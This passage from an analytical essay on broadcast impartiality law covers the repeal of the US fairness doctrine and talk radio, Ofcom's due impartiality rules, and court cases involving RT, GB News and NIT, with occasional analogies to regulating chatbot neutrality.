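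Satellite distribution fits the timing better. *From the Dial to the Aisle* (Pienkny, 2025) describes how cheaper satellite links allowed AM stations that could not afford to make their own talk shows to carry national ones. Rush Limbaugh's conservative programme went national in 1988 and was on 610 stations by 1993. Because the cheaper links and the repeal arrived at about the same time, a national trend cannot separate their effects. They may also have reinforced each other, since a cheap partisan show was more attractive to a station that no longer had to air opposing views.

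The general fairness doctrine required less than some accounts claim. Limbaugh said in 2007 that stations would have had to give airtime to activists who phoned in after his show, and Pienkny writes that three hours of partisan commentary would have required an equal block for the other side, but the doctrine required neither. The personal attack rule did entitle people to reply, and it remained in force throughout talk radio's first decade of growth.

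Changes in ownership came too late to start the talk radio boom. Berry and Sobieraj (2011), in *Understanding the Rise of Talk Radio*, attribute the format's growth to digital music and to deregulation that moved production from local stations to large companies such as Clear Channel. According to The Wilson Quarterly's (2012) summary of their argument, many stations switched to talk because music had become unprofitable. This is a plausible account of the 2000s, but most of the consolidation followed a 1996 law that lifted the national limit on how many radio stations one company could own, and Hazlett and Sosa's data end in 1995. Cable television was also spreading in these years and could have either increased demand for talk radio or competed with it, but format counts can't distinguish between these effects.

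So repeal probably contributed to the growth of talk radio, together with satellites and the loss of music to FM. But that growth does not show that stations broadcast the contrasting views the doctrine's supporters had wanted. The yearbook recorded formats but not viewpoints, so a station that broadcast one side all day would count as a gain in information. By 2010, according to Pienkny, eight of the ten most popular radio hosts were conservative and none were liberal.

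### Did repeal polarize American politics?

Many people blame the repeal for the polarization of American politics. Rush Limbaugh's radio show went national a year after the doctrine ended, and the parties grew further apart. Two recent studies support part of this explanation.

Xiong (2024), in *Political Talk Radio and Rural Conservatism*, reasoned that people would hear more talk radio if they had few FM stations to choose from and spent a long time driving. Survey data from the 1990s supported this. After 1988, the Republican share of the vote rose more in counties with few FM stations and long commutes than elsewhere. Long commutes made no such difference where the government restricts radio transmission, which is good evidence that radio, rather than some other feature of places with long commutes, caused the shift.

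Pienkny took a different approach, using data on 576 counties that contain about two-thirds of the US population. Areas where talk radio had a small share of listening in 1980 had more room for it to grow, so he used the 1980 share to predict later growth. He then compared the quarter of counties with the most predicted growth to the quarter with the least. The first group moved 4.1 percentage points further towards the Republicans in presidential elections and 5.8 points further in House elections. The gap had appeared by 1992, and there was no sign of it in elections before the repeal.

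Both studies estimate the effect of talk radio, not the effect of repeal. The FCC dropped the doctrine everywhere on the same day, so no county kept it for comparison. Anyone who attributes these votes to the repeal has to assume that talk radio would not have grown without it, and the satellite evidence makes that doubtful. The doctrine also had not kept partisan broadcasters such as Hargis and McIntire off the air in the 1960s.

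A shift towards one party is also different from polarization, in which the two sides move apart. Pienkny finds that Republican representatives from the more exposed areas became more ideologically extreme, which is closer to the popular claim. But the parties in Congress had been moving apart since the 1970s. Fox News, which launched in 1996, reached its viewers by cable and satellite and did not need a broadcast licence, so restoring the doctrine for radio and television stations would not have covered it. The evidence supports a more modest claim, that repeal made partisan radio easier to run and partisan radio shifted some voters. We cannot tell from it how polarized the country would be if the doctrine had survived.

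### A duty triggered by speaking

The FCC could have tried to fix the chilling effect by more strictly enforcing the duty to cover controversial issues, so that avoiding them became risky too. It refused because officials would then have been choosing subjects for broadcasters. Chief Judge Patricia Wald, dissenting in part in 1989, thought the commission should at least have kept that duty when it dropped the duty to air replies. She pointed out that it had not identified any harm from requiring coverage, and called the decision "deregulation running riot". Her colleagues accepted the FCC's prediction that stations would cover controversial issues voluntarily once they no longer had to air replies.

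A neutrality rule for chatbots could recreate the incentive that worried the FCC, which was to avoid controversial subjects. Suppose a regulator fined a developer whenever its chatbot gave a lopsided answer about a carbon tax, but did nothing when the chatbot declined to discuss the tax. The developer's safest course would be to make it decline. The developer would largely avoid one of the broadcasters' costs, because a chatbot can present an opposing argument in a few sentences without displacing advertising. But the legal risk would remain and might be greater, because the developer would be responsible for millions of conversations it could not check beforehand. To remove the incentive, the rule would also have to penalize unjustified refusals. The fairness doctrine formally required stations to cover controversial issues, but stations that stayed silent faced almost no risk of punishment.

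## How does the British rule define due impartiality?

The British duty, like the American duty to air opposing views, applies only when a broadcaster raises a subject. Ofcom's draft broadcasting code included a principle of encouraging a wide range of views on political matters. The Welsh-language broadcaster S4C objected that this seemed to oblige stations to stimulate public interest in politics. Ofcom deleted the principle, saying that without statutory support it was "an aspiration rather than a principle". Public service channels such as ITV have separate obligations to carry news and current affairs, but most other stations can avoid controversy altogether without breaching the impartiality rules.

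### News, controversy and major matters

Section 319 of the *Communications Act 2003* requires Ofcom to set standards that keep broadcast news duly accurate and duly impartial. Section 320 adds duties for the coverage of political subjects. Section Five of Ofcom's code implements both in 13 rules, with different requirements for news, for political controversy and public policy, and for major current issues.

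The news rule covers every topic, so even a report on a football club's finances must be duly impartial. Broadcasters need not find an opposing view for every story, however. Neither Parliament nor Ofcom has defined news. Ofcom looks for signs such as a newsreader addressing the audience or a running order of short items, and regards long discussions and interviews as more typical of current affairs. The distinction matters because only news is subject to the statutory duty of accuracy, and it has stricter limits on who may present it.

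Outside the news, the rules apply to political or industrial issues that politicians, industry or the media are debating. They also apply to current public policy, whether or not anyone disputes it, so a council's settled parking policy would count. A station can achieve due impartiality on these matters within one programme or over a series. Local radio need only avoid a significant imbalance of views across all its programmes on an issue.

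Major matters are generally those of national importance. The rule for these is stricter: broadcasters must include a wide range of significant views and give each due weight, and any linked programmes must also be timely. Section 320 of the *Communications Act 2003* also requires Ofcom to consider each major matter separately, so a station can't offset a one-sided programme on immigration with a programme on tax that leans the other way.

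Parliament has since written a similar duty into the *Communications Act 2003* for "Tier 1" on-demand services, a category meant for major streaming platforms.

### What "due" means

Ofcom's draft code defined impartiality as requiring fairness, accuracy and an appropriate level of objectivity and even-handedness. Channel 4 and Five replied that fairness concerns how broadcasters treat people and organisations, not ideas. Ofcom accepted that these qualities might help a broadcaster to be impartial, but agreed that they do not define impartiality. The final code defines impartiality only as not favouring a side, so most of the rule's meaning depends on the word "due".

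Ofcom lists four things that can change how much impartiality is due:

- **The subject.** A British station must be impartial about an American presidential election, but Ofcom may expect less of it than on a British one.
- **The type of programme and channel.** A serious documentary on a current controversy has to do more than a historical drama.
- **What the audience is likely to expect.** Listeners who choose an opinionated phone-in know that the host will have opinions.
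- **How clearly the broadcaster signals the content.** A presenter can announce at the start that a programme is a personal view.

Audience expectation and signalling come from section 319, which requires Ofcom to consider both when it sets standards. "Due" can also make the requirement stricter. Ofcom's guidance on accuracy, for example, sets a higher standard for matters of particular public interest.

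Section 320 requires impartiality "on the part of the person providing the service", which Ofcom takes to mean the licensee, its officers and people with editorial responsibility. The ban on airing opinions therefore covers them, even when they speak personally, but not a current affairs presenter. This makes the rule different from strict neutrality. In its guidance, Ofcom calls it "essential" that current affairs programmes can take a position, including a highly critical one.

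Equal airtime would also be impractical for some formats, since broadcasters cannot control who calls a phone-in. Walsh adds that the law requires Ofcom to consider broadcasters' editorial freedom and the audience's freedom of expression, and that Ofcom does not expect every service to use the same approach.

### How a station can include the other side

A station can spread its coverage over several programmes if they run on the same service, deal with the same or related issues within an appropriate period, and suit a similar audience. It should normally tell the audience that the programmes are linked. Ofcom says that balancing an 8 p.m. programme with a single programme at 3 a.m. would almost certainly be unacceptable. The official notes to the *Communications Act 2003* describe a looser test, in which balance is judged over all the programmes on a service, but the Act itself refers to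 a series and leaves Ofcom to define one. Relying on a later programme is risky. GB News planned a follow-up with Labour that never aired, and a judge ruled that the channel had "no plan B", according to RadioToday's *GB News loses court challenge over Ofcom fine* (2026).

Personal-view programmes can be openly partial. The broadcaster must identify them as personal views at the outset, though radio phone-in hosts whose opinions are well known are exempt. The programme or series must still represent alternative views adequately. Presenters may argue with those views but may not include them only to dismiss them.

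If opponents refuse to appear, the programme can go ahead, but their refusal does not excuse an imbalance. The presenter can put the opponents' arguments to a guest, or challenge the guest more critically. The station can summarise the missing view objectively and in context, using public statements if necessary. Opponents therefore can't stop a programme by staying away, as the FCC worried in 1949 that they could.

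### Politicians as presenters

Politicians may not act as newsreaders, interviewers or reporters in news programmes unless, exceptionally, it is editorially justified. The station must then state their political allegiance. They may present current affairs programmes, including phone-ins, unless they are standing in a current or imminent election. Ofcom's *Politicians presenting programmes on TV and radio* found no consensus among audiences for banning them from current affairs, although audiences expected broadcasters to take extra care.

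Ofcom used to hold that a programme could be both news and current affairs. In February 2025, in a case that GB News brought, the High Court decided that it could not. The rule on politicians therefore did not cover an MP who read out breaking news during a current affairs show. Ofcom proposed extending the rule to all types of programme, but many respondents feared that this would in effect ban politicians from presenting anything.

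In October 2025, Ofcom kept the rule's wording but changed the guidance (Ofcom, 2025). If an MP presents news in a non-news programme, Ofcom will now probably consider the MP's status, the nature of the story and the MP's position on it when deciding whether the news was duly impartial. The exception for news programmes covers only circumstances that the broadcaster could not foresee or control. The definition of a politician now includes members of the House of Lords and representatives of political parties, but no longer includes activists.

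Steven Barnett, a professor who has advised Parliament on broadcasting, thinks the distinction between news and current affairs is "entirely contrived". Barnett (2026), in *Ofcom is not doing its job on impartiality*, cites an analysis of a week of GB News evening programmes by Stewart Purvis and Chris Banatvala, both formerly of Ofcom. They found that 39 of the 42 subjects covered were news events of the day, which is good evidence that viewers would struggle to tell news from current affairs. The programmes were still subject to impartiality rules, because the rules on political controversy apply to current affairs as well. The category mainly affects who may present a programme. The government told Byline Times in October 2026 that ministers were "exploring what action to take" about MPs who work as presenters, according to Mortimer (2026), in *Former Ofcom Standards Chief Condemns Watchdog's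 'Two Tier' Approach to GB News*.

### The BBC's wider version

Ofcom's original code left impartiality at the BBC to the BBC's governors. Ofcom's rules now cover the BBC's British services, but the BBC's *Editorial Guidelines* go further. They apply due impartiality to all BBC output and count disputes in religion, science, finance, culture and ethics as controversial subjects, even when no politician is involved. They also bar news and current affairs presenters from giving personal opinions on such subjects, which Ofcom allows in current affairs.

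Bridcut's 2007 report for the BBC, *From Seesaw to Wagon Wheel*, proposed replacing one metaphor for impartiality with another. A seesaw has two sides, such as government and opposition or employers and unions, and the broadcaster tries to keep it level. The wagon wheel is a diagram from televised cricket that shows each of a batsman's shots as a line, with the lines varying in direction and length. Bridcut thought this was closer to public opinion in Britain, where many arguments no longer divided people by party.

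In coverage of assisted dying, the seesaw approach would include one supporter and one opponent of a bill. The wheel approach might also include a disabled campaigner who fears pressure on vulnerable people, a doctor who wants better palliative care before any change in the law, and a patient who thinks the bill is too narrow. The wheel approach makes it easier to notice who is missing, but it also makes compliance harder to check, because nobody can say how many viewpoints are enough.

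### An hour-long phone-in on assisted dying

Imagine that Parliament is considering a bill to allow assisted dying for terminally ill adults, and a national commercial talk station spends an hour on it. The host, a journalist with well-known opinions, says at the start that she supports the bill. Nine callers agree with her, four disagree and one is undecided. A palliative care doctor who opposes the bill gets an eight-minute interview. The host asks supporters how the law would protect people who feel they are a burden, and reads out a fair summary of a disability group's objections.

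The bill is a major matter of public policy, so the station must include a wide range of significant views in that hour or in clearly linked programmes. The subject raises the standard, because legislators are about to decide a question of life and death. The format and the channel give the station some freedom, since Ofcom does not require equal numbers of views in a phone-in and the station's listeners expect hosts to have opinions. A stand-in host on a classical music station would have to make clear that the programme was a personal view, because listeners there would not expect one. Here the host has stated her position and the opposing arguments get serious attention, so the programme probably complies.

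These are the likely results under Ofcom's rules and guidance, but Ofcom would judge a real case on all its facts, and small changes to them could alter the result.

| Change to the programme | Likely result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve callers support the bill and two oppose it | Complies | The doctor, the summary and the host's questions still give opponents due weight |
| No opponents ring, the doctor cancels, and the host simply argues for the bill | Breach | The station is responsible for impartiality whoever rings |
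| No opponents appear, but the host explains their case fairly and tests supporters against it | Probably complies | Summaries and challenge can replace an absent speaker |
| A producer asks a colleague to pose as an opposing caller | Not an acceptable remedy | Stations may encourage different callers but should not "manufacture" them |
| The host mocks each opponent and cuts them off | Breach | She is using their views only to promote her own |
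| The hour is one-sided, but the host announces an opposing programme at the same time the next day, and it airs | Can comply | The programmes are clearly linked and timely |
| The host conceals that the campaign for the bill pays her | Breach | Presenters must disclose such interests |
| The station's chief executive hosts and supports the bill | Breach | The licensee's own views may not go on air, however balanced the rest is |
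| An MP hosts and supports the bill | Can comply | The MP must not be an election candidate, and should leave any news of the bill to a newsreader |
| A local station airs an hour with only supporters | May comply | Ofcom looks for a significant imbalance across all of the station's programmes on the issue |

### Can "due" justify any decision?

The main objection to the British rule is that a regulator could use the word "due" to justify whatever result it liked. It could excuse one programme because of its format or audience, then condemn a similar one because of its subject. During the drafting of the code, the Association of International Broadcasters warned that it would be hard to determine an "appropriate range of views".

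Audience expectation is the factor most open to abuse. A channel that is partisan for long enough will attract viewers who expect partisanship, and could then argue that it owes them less impartiality. Barnett's complaint that Ofcom has been too lenient with GB News is partly about this. He reports that when an MP raised the issue in October 2026, Ofcom's new chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, encouraged two of its critics to set up "a left-wing version of GB News". A left-wing rival would add external pluralism, but section 320 requires each service to be duly impartial on its own. The rules do set a minimum, because even a clearly labelled personal-view programme needs adequate alternative views, but Ofcom judges how much is adequate.

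The usual reply is that broadcasters can predict Ofcom's decisions from the ones it has already published. Ofcom's guidance lists past cases under most of the rules. Under the rule on presenters' opinions, for instance, it lists a 2007 breach by George Galloway's Talksport show and a 2017 LBC show, presented by Sadiq Khan, that Ofcom cleared. Galloway was an MP and Khan was mayor of London, so having a politician as host did not by itself determine whether a show broke the rule.

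This helps most with conduct that recurs, such as ridiculing opponents or leaving one side out, and less with borderline cases. For the main news rule, the 2024 guidance lists 23 breaches and only four cases that Ofcom cleared, resolved or did not pursue, so producers can learn more from it about what went wrong than about how far they can safely go. The precedents can also disappear. After the High Court quashed two decisions against GB News in 2025, Ofcom rescinded three more (Tobitt, 2025, *Ofcom backs away from change to rule over politicians acting as presenters*). The producer of the assisted-dying phone-in could confidently predict trouble if the host mocked every opponent, but would find it much harder to predict how much allowance Ofcom would make for a station whose listeners had come to expect one side.

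## What have courts said about enforcing impartiality?

A broadcaster that disagrees with an Ofcom decision can ask the High Court for judicial review. The judge decides whether Ofcom understood the law and acted within it, and does not normally replace Ofcom's opinion of the programme with their own. Broadcasters can also rely on Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects free expression. A government may restrict that freedom only by law, and only where the restriction is necessary in a democratic society for a recognised purpose, such as protecting the rights of others.

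### RT and the argument from the wider media

In March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, was poisoned in Salisbury along with his daughter. The British government blamed Russia. RT, a channel that the Russian government funded and Ofcom licensed, covered the poisoning in two editions of George Galloway's programme *Sputnik*. Ofcom found that these and five other RT programmes, mostly about American policy in Syria, had breached the impartiality rules. It fined RT £200,000 and ordered it to broadcast a summary of the findings.

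In the High Court case *RT v Ofcom* (2020), RT did not challenge the impartiality duty. It accepted that all but one of the programmes were partial on their own, but argued that Ofcom should not have judged them in isolation. Almost every other British outlet was reporting the government's account of the poisoning, which RT called the "dominant media narrative". RT said it had no need to repeat that account because its viewers already knew it and had tuned in for the Russian one. It argued that its programmes added to the balance of what viewers saw overall.

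The High Court rejected the argument, partly because of the Communications Act's wording and purpose. The Act requires impartiality from "the person providing the service", so what other broadcasters do cannot count. Before the Act became law, the government had described impartial broadcasting as a counterweight to other, often partial, sources of news, whereas RT wanted those sources to balance its own broadcasts.

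The judges' stronger objection was practical. They called the dominant narrative a "nebulous" concept that a broadcaster could not reliably identify in advance, so compliance would be "a matter of luck rather than judgment". The idea would also have had the odd effect of letting a channel be as one-sided as it liked if it opposed the dominant narrative, while channels that agreed with it would still have had to find opponents.

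RT appealed. Its main argument in the Court of Appeal (*RT v. Ofcom*, 2021) was that one-sided programmes could not have harmed its viewers, because it was vanishingly unlikely that any of them had not heard who the government blamed for the poisoning. Sir Geoffrey Vos, who gave the judgment, replied that regular RT viewers might sympathise with Russia and get the rest of their news from similar sources online. He held that even if most of them did know the opposing view, that was not enough to outweigh the duty of impartiality. He had also watched the programmes and found that they mentioned opposing views only sarcastically or to ridicule them.

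This part of the reasoning is less convincing. Vos accepted that Ofcom had not analysed how omitting views might harm viewers, and he treated online echo chambers as common knowledge without citing evidence. He also approved the High Court's statement that exempting "even … one programme" would severely harm political discourse, which is hard to believe of a channel with an average audience of 3,400. The better justification is that Parliament had chosen a general rule, which RT had not challenged, and that RT could still broadcast the Russian view if it included others, or put the same programmes online, where the rule did not apply.

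RT also pointed out that Ofcom had never accused the programmes of inaccuracy. Ofcom answered that neither it nor viewers could check RT's claims, which made it more important to hear another side.

The courts upheld the fine too. The legal maximum was £250,000 or 5 per cent of a broadcaster's revenue from commercial sources, whichever was greater. The £200,000 fine was a very high proportion of RT's small commercial revenue, but RT had also received about $323 million from the Russian state in 2017. The High Court held that Ofcom could take the state funding into account, because otherwise fines would hardly deter a government-funded channel with no advertisers.

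A chatbot developer could make almost the same argument as RT, that users can easily find the other side in a newspaper or from a rival chatbot. The reply about uncertainty would apply at least as strongly, because the developer knows even less than a broadcaster about what else each user has read.

### Which other programmes count

RT also said that it had balanced the disputed programmes elsewhere in its own schedule. Its news bulletins had reported other views, and it had shown the prime minister's statements to Parliament live. The High Court held that such material was relevant only if it belonged to a clearly linked series, because otherwise a viewer of one programme would see the other only by chance.

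The Court of Appeal thought this went slightly too far. Under Ofcom's code, context matters, and it includes the programmes scheduled before and after the one in question. Ofcom therefore had to consider neighbouring programmes, although it could give them much less weight than linked ones. Unlinked programmes at other times did not count. The court accepted RT's argument on this point but dismissed its appeal, because Ofcom had considered the neighbouring programmes.

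### Politicians who read the news

The first GB News case concerned two moments in *State of the Nation*, a current affairs show presented by Jacob Rees-Mogg, who was then a Conservative MP. In May 2023 he read out a short announcement of the verdict in a civil case against Donald Trump. In June he interviewed a correspondent live about killings in Nottingham that day. Ofcom found that both broadcasts broke the rule against politicians presenting news programmes and the general rule that news must be duly impartial.

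In *GB News -v- Ofcom* (2025), the High Court ruled against Ofcom on both the rule on politicians and the general impartiality rule. The rule on politicians did not apply, because a current affairs programme could not also be a news programme. The general rule covers news "in whatever form", including a news item inside another kind of show, but Ofcom had wrongly assumed that an item was partial because a politician had presented it. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's summary, *High Court quashes Ofcom's decisions against GB News*, explains that the rule requires "a full contextual analysis rather than a presumption of partiality".

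Stanley (2026), in *A fine old mess*, recalls watching the Nottingham segment live and says that Rees-Mogg read out official updates without significant discussion or comment. The fact that an MP read the report does not establish that it favoured a side, though one can reasonably object to an MP doing a newsreader's job.

Mrs Justice Collins Rice added that, if her reading of the rules was right, Ofcom had been enforcing a meaning that did not meet Article 10's requirement to be "prescribed by law". The need for clear rules had helped Ofcom in 2020, because RT's alternative was so vague, but it counted against Ofcom in 2025 because, on her reading, the regulator had been enforcing a requirement that was not in its code.

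Ofcom had never lost a case of this kind before, according to CMS's *OFCOM decisions quashed following GB News' judicial review*. The judge sent the two decisions back for reconsideration, but Ofcom did not try to reach the same conclusions on other grounds. It removed the decisions from GB News's record and dropped six other investigations, according to Wilkins (2025) in *High Court overturns Ofcom's decisions on breach of due impartiality rules*. Under its revised guidance of October 2025, Ofcom looks at the particular MP and story, which is much closer to the analysis the judge had asked for.

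### The People's Forum

The second case was about a whole programme, *People's Forum: The Prime Minister*, which GB News broadcast in February 2024. Rishi Sunak took questions from a studio audience in a live, hour-long broadcast, with a general election due within a year. Ofcom received 547 complaints, according to Advanced Television's *GB News faces Ofcom sanction*.

Ofcom accepted that a broadcaster could use this format and that some of the audience's questions were critical. But the questioners could not respond to Sunak's answers, and the presenter hardly challenged them. Sunak also criticised Labour, and nobody presented Labour's side. Ofcom concluded in May 2024 that he had a "mostly uncontested platform" on major matters of policy. A critical question therefore does not supply an opposing view if the politician's answer goes unchallenged.

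GB News mainly argued that the programme was the first of a series. It said it had been arranging an equivalent hour with Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, and that Labour put the plan on hold once Ofcom announced its investigation. The channel's chief executive, Angelos Frangopoulos, argued that Ofcom had acted too soon because it had not first asked for the background. If GB News is right about Labour's reasons, the investigation helped prevent a programme that might have corrected the imbalance.

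In October 2024 Ofcom fined GB News £100,000 for what it called a serious and repeated breach, and directed it to broadcast a statement of the findings. GB News had already asked the High Court to stop the sanctions process. The court refused, although the judge considered the channel's underlying case "reasonably arguable", according to The Anglo-Celt's *GB News loses High Court bid to block Ofcom sanction*. Ofcom then agreed not to enforce the penalty until the litigation ended.

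Collins Rice heard this case as well, and on 4 December 2026 she dismissed GB News's challenge to Ofcom's breach finding and refused permission to challenge the fine. GB News should have made other arrangements in case Labour did not take part, but it had "no plan B". RadioToday quotes her conclusion that this led to "a failure to maintain a duly impartial outcome". The London Economic's *Cough up! High Court tells GB News to pay £100,000 fine* (2026) reports that the court gave weight to the approaching election, the prominence of the platform, and the lack of sufficient alternative views in that programme or any later one.

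In Britain, a sincere plan to achieve impartiality in a later programme is not a defence if that programme never appears. This is stricter than the American fairness doctrine, under which the FCC asked whether a station had acted reasonably and in good faith. Intention still matters when Ofcom sets a penalty, because under its guidelines it considers whether a breach was deliberate or reckless.

Judging by outcomes could let a political party put a broadcaster in breach by agreeing to appear and then withdrawing after its rival's programme had aired, but Ofcom's rules mostly avoid this because the broadcaster has other ways to comply. GB News could have had its presenter press Sunak on Labour's criticisms or summarise them fairly. It could also have waited until it had a firm date for Starmer and announced that date on air. Each option would have made the programme less attractive to a prime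 minister who wanted to speak directly to voters, which may be a large part of why GB News did none of them.

The day after the judgment, GB News was still considering an appeal. In a statement that Stanley prints in full, GB News promised that the *People's Forum* would return in 2027 and welcomed Ofcom's and the court's recognition that the format can comply with the code.

### Closing a channel

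In April 2022 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled on a much harsher penalty in *NIT v Moldova*. NIT was a private television channel with national coverage, close to Moldova's Communist Party, which had lost power in 2009. Moldovan law required internal pluralism, meaning that each broadcaster had to reflect a range of political views. The broadcasting council found that NIT's news bulletins persistently favoured the Communists and disparaged the parties in government. After a series of lighter penalties, it revoked NIT's licence in April 2012. NIT said the authorities were silencing an opposition channel.

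The Grand Chamber found no violation of Article 10, by fourteen votes to three. It accepted part of RT's argument in London, that variety across a country's channels can sometimes make up for one channel's slant. But it held that having several channels is not enough if their content is not diverse overall, and it gave each state considerable freedom in how it combines internal and external pluralism. Moldova could therefore choose a strict internal rule, but the judgment does not require other states to do the same. They could still let partisan channels balance one another.

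Because revoking a licence is so severe, the court also examined how Moldova had done it. The council had started with milder penalties, NIT could challenge the decision in the national courts, and the judges saw no adequate proof of a political motive. NIT could still publish online and apply for a new licence after a year. The court's decision depends mostly on these safeguards. Without them, the case would be hard to distinguish from a new government taking its main critic off the air.

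### Judging two years of output

In October 2025, Germany's Federal Administrative Court considered a Bavarian woman's challenge to the monthly levy that almost every German household pays for public broadcasting. She argued that the broadcasters did not offer a real diversity of opinion and acted as a mouthpiece for the state. A Bavarian court had dismissed this argument as irrelevant because the levy pays for the opportunity to watch, whatever is on.

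The federal judges disagreed, but they held that the levy would be unconstitutional only if the public broadcasters' entire output grossly failed to provide a balanced range of subjects and opinions over a long period, which they put at two years or more. A court would normally have to investigate such a claim only if expert research supported it. The judges regarded perfect balance as a goal that broadcasters can only approach, and they wanted to protect editorial freedom. They sent the case back to Bavaria and said they strongly doubted that the woman's existing evidence would be enough.

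An English court would have examined a single programme and perhaps a linked one. This difference in scope comes largely from what was at stake. RT and GB News faced fines for particular broadcasts, so Ofcom had to prove that those broadcasts broke the rules. NIT lost its licence for repeated breaches. One bad programme could hardly justify the Bavarian claimant's demand to stop paying for a whole broadcasting system.

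Each approach also misses some kinds of bias. If a channel reports every immigration story fairly but runs three a night and seldom mentions housing or wages, every programme might pass Ofcom's test, and only a long study of the schedule would reveal the pattern. But such a study could easily overlook one unchallenged hour with a prime minister before an election. The German approach also needs a way to combine different subjects, and the American Security Council Education Foundation failed on this point when it pooled a year of CBS news.

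Chatbots can likewise be judged on single answers or on averages over thousands of them. The English courts' reasoning about viewers who miss the balancing material applies even more clearly to a person who asks one question, so a good average should not excuse a badly one-sided answer. But a single answer is weak evidence about a chatbot, which might answer differently the next time.

The campaign group Good Law Project is suing Ofcom for refusing to investigate 11 TalkTV programmes that the group considers transphobic. According to the group's account, *WIN* (2026), a judge has allowed the case to proceed on three of four grounds. One is that TalkTV undermined due impartiality by letting its presenters repeat the same views, so the case may test how English law treats repetition.

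### The wait for a final answer

| Case | Broadcast | Regulator's decision | Latest ruling | Time from broadcast to ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT | March–April 2018 | December 2018 | October 2021 | about three and a half years |
| GB News, *State of the Nation* | May–June 2023 | March 2024 | February 2025 | about 21 months |
| GB News, *People's Forum* | February 2024 | May 2024 | December 2026 | almost 34 months |
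| NIT | before April 2012 | April 2012 | April 2022 | more than ten years |

The Bavarian claim concerned payments for the winter of 2021–22, and it went back to the lower court without a final answer.

Litigation took up most of this time. Ofcom took about three months to decide that the *People's Forum* had broken the rules, and the courts took another two and a half years to settle whether Ofcom was right. Stanley explains that Ofcom also added some delay by postponing its decision on the penalty during the 2024 election campaign. Starmer had won the election more than two years before the judgment. Viewers who had watched Sunak's hour never got the other half of the series. In the American rent-control case of 1980, by contrast, KKHI had aired the other side before the vote.

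Faster enforcement would also have drawbacks. If Ofcom had been able to punish GB News immediately over *State of the Nation*, it would have done so under a rule it had misread. A regulator could reduce this risk by asking for the missing views at once and leaving the fine for later. Even that request might be hard to defend in court if the station denied that any views were missing.

A late ruling can still clarify the rules for other broadcasters and deter them from violations, and Ofcom's guidelines describe deterrence as the central purpose of a penalty. For a chatbot, a delay of two or three years would create a further problem. The developer would probably have replaced the model by then, so a court might be ruling on answers that the current version no longer gives.

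## Who decides which questions are contested?

In the British court cases, broadcasters and Ofcom mostly argued about how to balance a programme. Someone must first decide whether its subject needs balancing at all. A report on a bank robbery does not need a guest who defends robbery, but a report on whether robbers should get longer sentences probably needs more than one view. Sentencing is a contested matter, meaning one on which the rules require more than one view. The word "impartial" does not define which matters are contested, so every balance rule depends on an earlier judgement about which ones are.

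### Consensus, controversy and deviance

The press scholar Daniel Hallin described how journalists decide which questions are contested in *The Uncensored War*, his 1986 book about coverage of the Vietnam War. Rosen (2009) draws his model as a doughnut. The hole is the zone of consensus, where journalists assume that everyone agrees and see no need to present another side. The doughnut itself is the zone of legitimate controversy, the only zone where they practise balance by quoting opposing views and staying out of the argument. Outside it is the zone of deviance, which contains views that journalists ignore or dismiss.

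Issues move between the zones. In *The Media and War*, an interview, Hallin argued that television coverage of the Vietnam War became more critical mainly after politicians in Washington had divided over the war, moving it from consensus to legitimate controversy. He disagreed with the popular belief that television lost the war for America by showing its horrors every night. By August 1970 the FCC (1970) was considering a series of fairness complaints about how the networks had covered the war.

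A question can also stop being treated as contested, as happened with the health danger of smoking. After Congress banned cigarette commercials, tobacco companies wanted airtime to answer the anti-smoking messages that remained. The FCC said that stations could reasonably treat the danger as no longer controversial, and the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld this in *Larus & Brother Co., Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1971). For the FCC, the relevant judgement was the one the station made "today", in light of developments since the Surgeon General's 1964 report had started the controversy. The companies were still arguing their side, so one determined opponent was evidently not enough to keep a question open.

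Hallin's model describes what journalists do but gives no standard for where the boundaries should be. The managers of WLBT in Jackson, Mississippi, treated support for racial integration as deviant while the national networks were covering it as a legitimate controversy. Many white viewers in Jackson would have agreed with the managers. A station that takes its boundaries from the viewers its managers listen to can therefore seem balanced to those viewers while shutting out much of its audience.

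### The exception for democratic principles

The UK Parliament set part of the boundary between contested and settled questions in section 6 of the *Broadcasting Act 1990*, which required the regulator of commercial television to draw up an impartiality code. The code had to make clear that due impartiality did not mean "absolute neutrality on every issue" or detachment from basic democratic principles. For example, a station reporting the theft of ballot boxes did not have to include someone who defended it.

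The Act did not list the principles, and most arguments about democracy are about how to apply them. For example, supporters and opponents of votes for prisoners both appeal to democratic principles, so a producer cannot use the exception to decide which side to leave out. The exception works best when someone attacks elections or free speech outright.

Section 320 of the present statute, the Communications Act 2003, has no equivalent of the sentence about democratic principles, though the Act kept other parts of the old section, such as the ban on a station's own opinions and the permission to balance a series as a whole. The BBC's guidelines still use the words about democratic principles. For commercial broadcasters, Ofcom would have to reach the same result by interpreting the word "due". It probably could, since a proposal to abolish elections is not owed much impartiality, but those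 broadcasters can no longer cite an explicit promise in the Act.

### Was the programme about pensions or about abuses?

People who agree that contested matters need balance may still disagree about which matter a programme dealt with. In September 1972, NBC broadcast *Pensions: The Broken Promise*, a documentary about workers who had lost the pensions they were counting on. One of them, Steven Duane, was left with nothing when a supermarket chain closed the warehouse where he was foreman. The campaign group Accuracy in Media complained that NBC had not shown any satisfied pensioners.

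NBC replied that its subject was "some problems in some pension plans". Nobody denied that those problems existed, so if that was the subject, there was no opposing side to present. The FCC thought the programme had also dealt with the overall performance of private pensions and the need to regulate them, which people did dispute, so it ordered NBC to broadcast more opposing views.

In 1974 a D.C. Circuit panel sided with NBC, holding that the FCC could reject a broadcaster's description of its own programme only if the description was unreasonable. Judge Harold Leventhal compared the documentary to a report that certain policemen take bribes, which is not a report on policemen in general. Few stations would make such exposés if each had to be followed by a programme about honest officers. On regulation, NBC had pointed out that none of the 35 witnesses at recent congressional hearings opposed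 reform altogether.

Chief Judge David Bazelon wanted the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and accused the panel of "divide and conquer" tactics. He thought the documentary made a general argument for reform, but the panel had broken it into separate points, such as eligibility rules and inadequate payments, that each looked uncontroversial. Under that approach, a station could campaign for one side of any question as long as it stuck to facts and left viewers to draw the conclusion. Bazelon attributed the agreement among the witnesses to opponents of reform uniting behind a weak bill because they expected it to do them the least damage.

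Leventhal's approach protects investigative journalism, but a broadcaster can nearly always describe its programme narrowly enough to leave nothing in dispute. Bazelon's approach would catch disguised advocacy but would require officials to decide what a programme implied. The court never settled the disagreement. It vacated its judgment in July 1975, after Congress had passed a pension law and the FCC had suggested that the case was moot.

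### An issue can also be too broad

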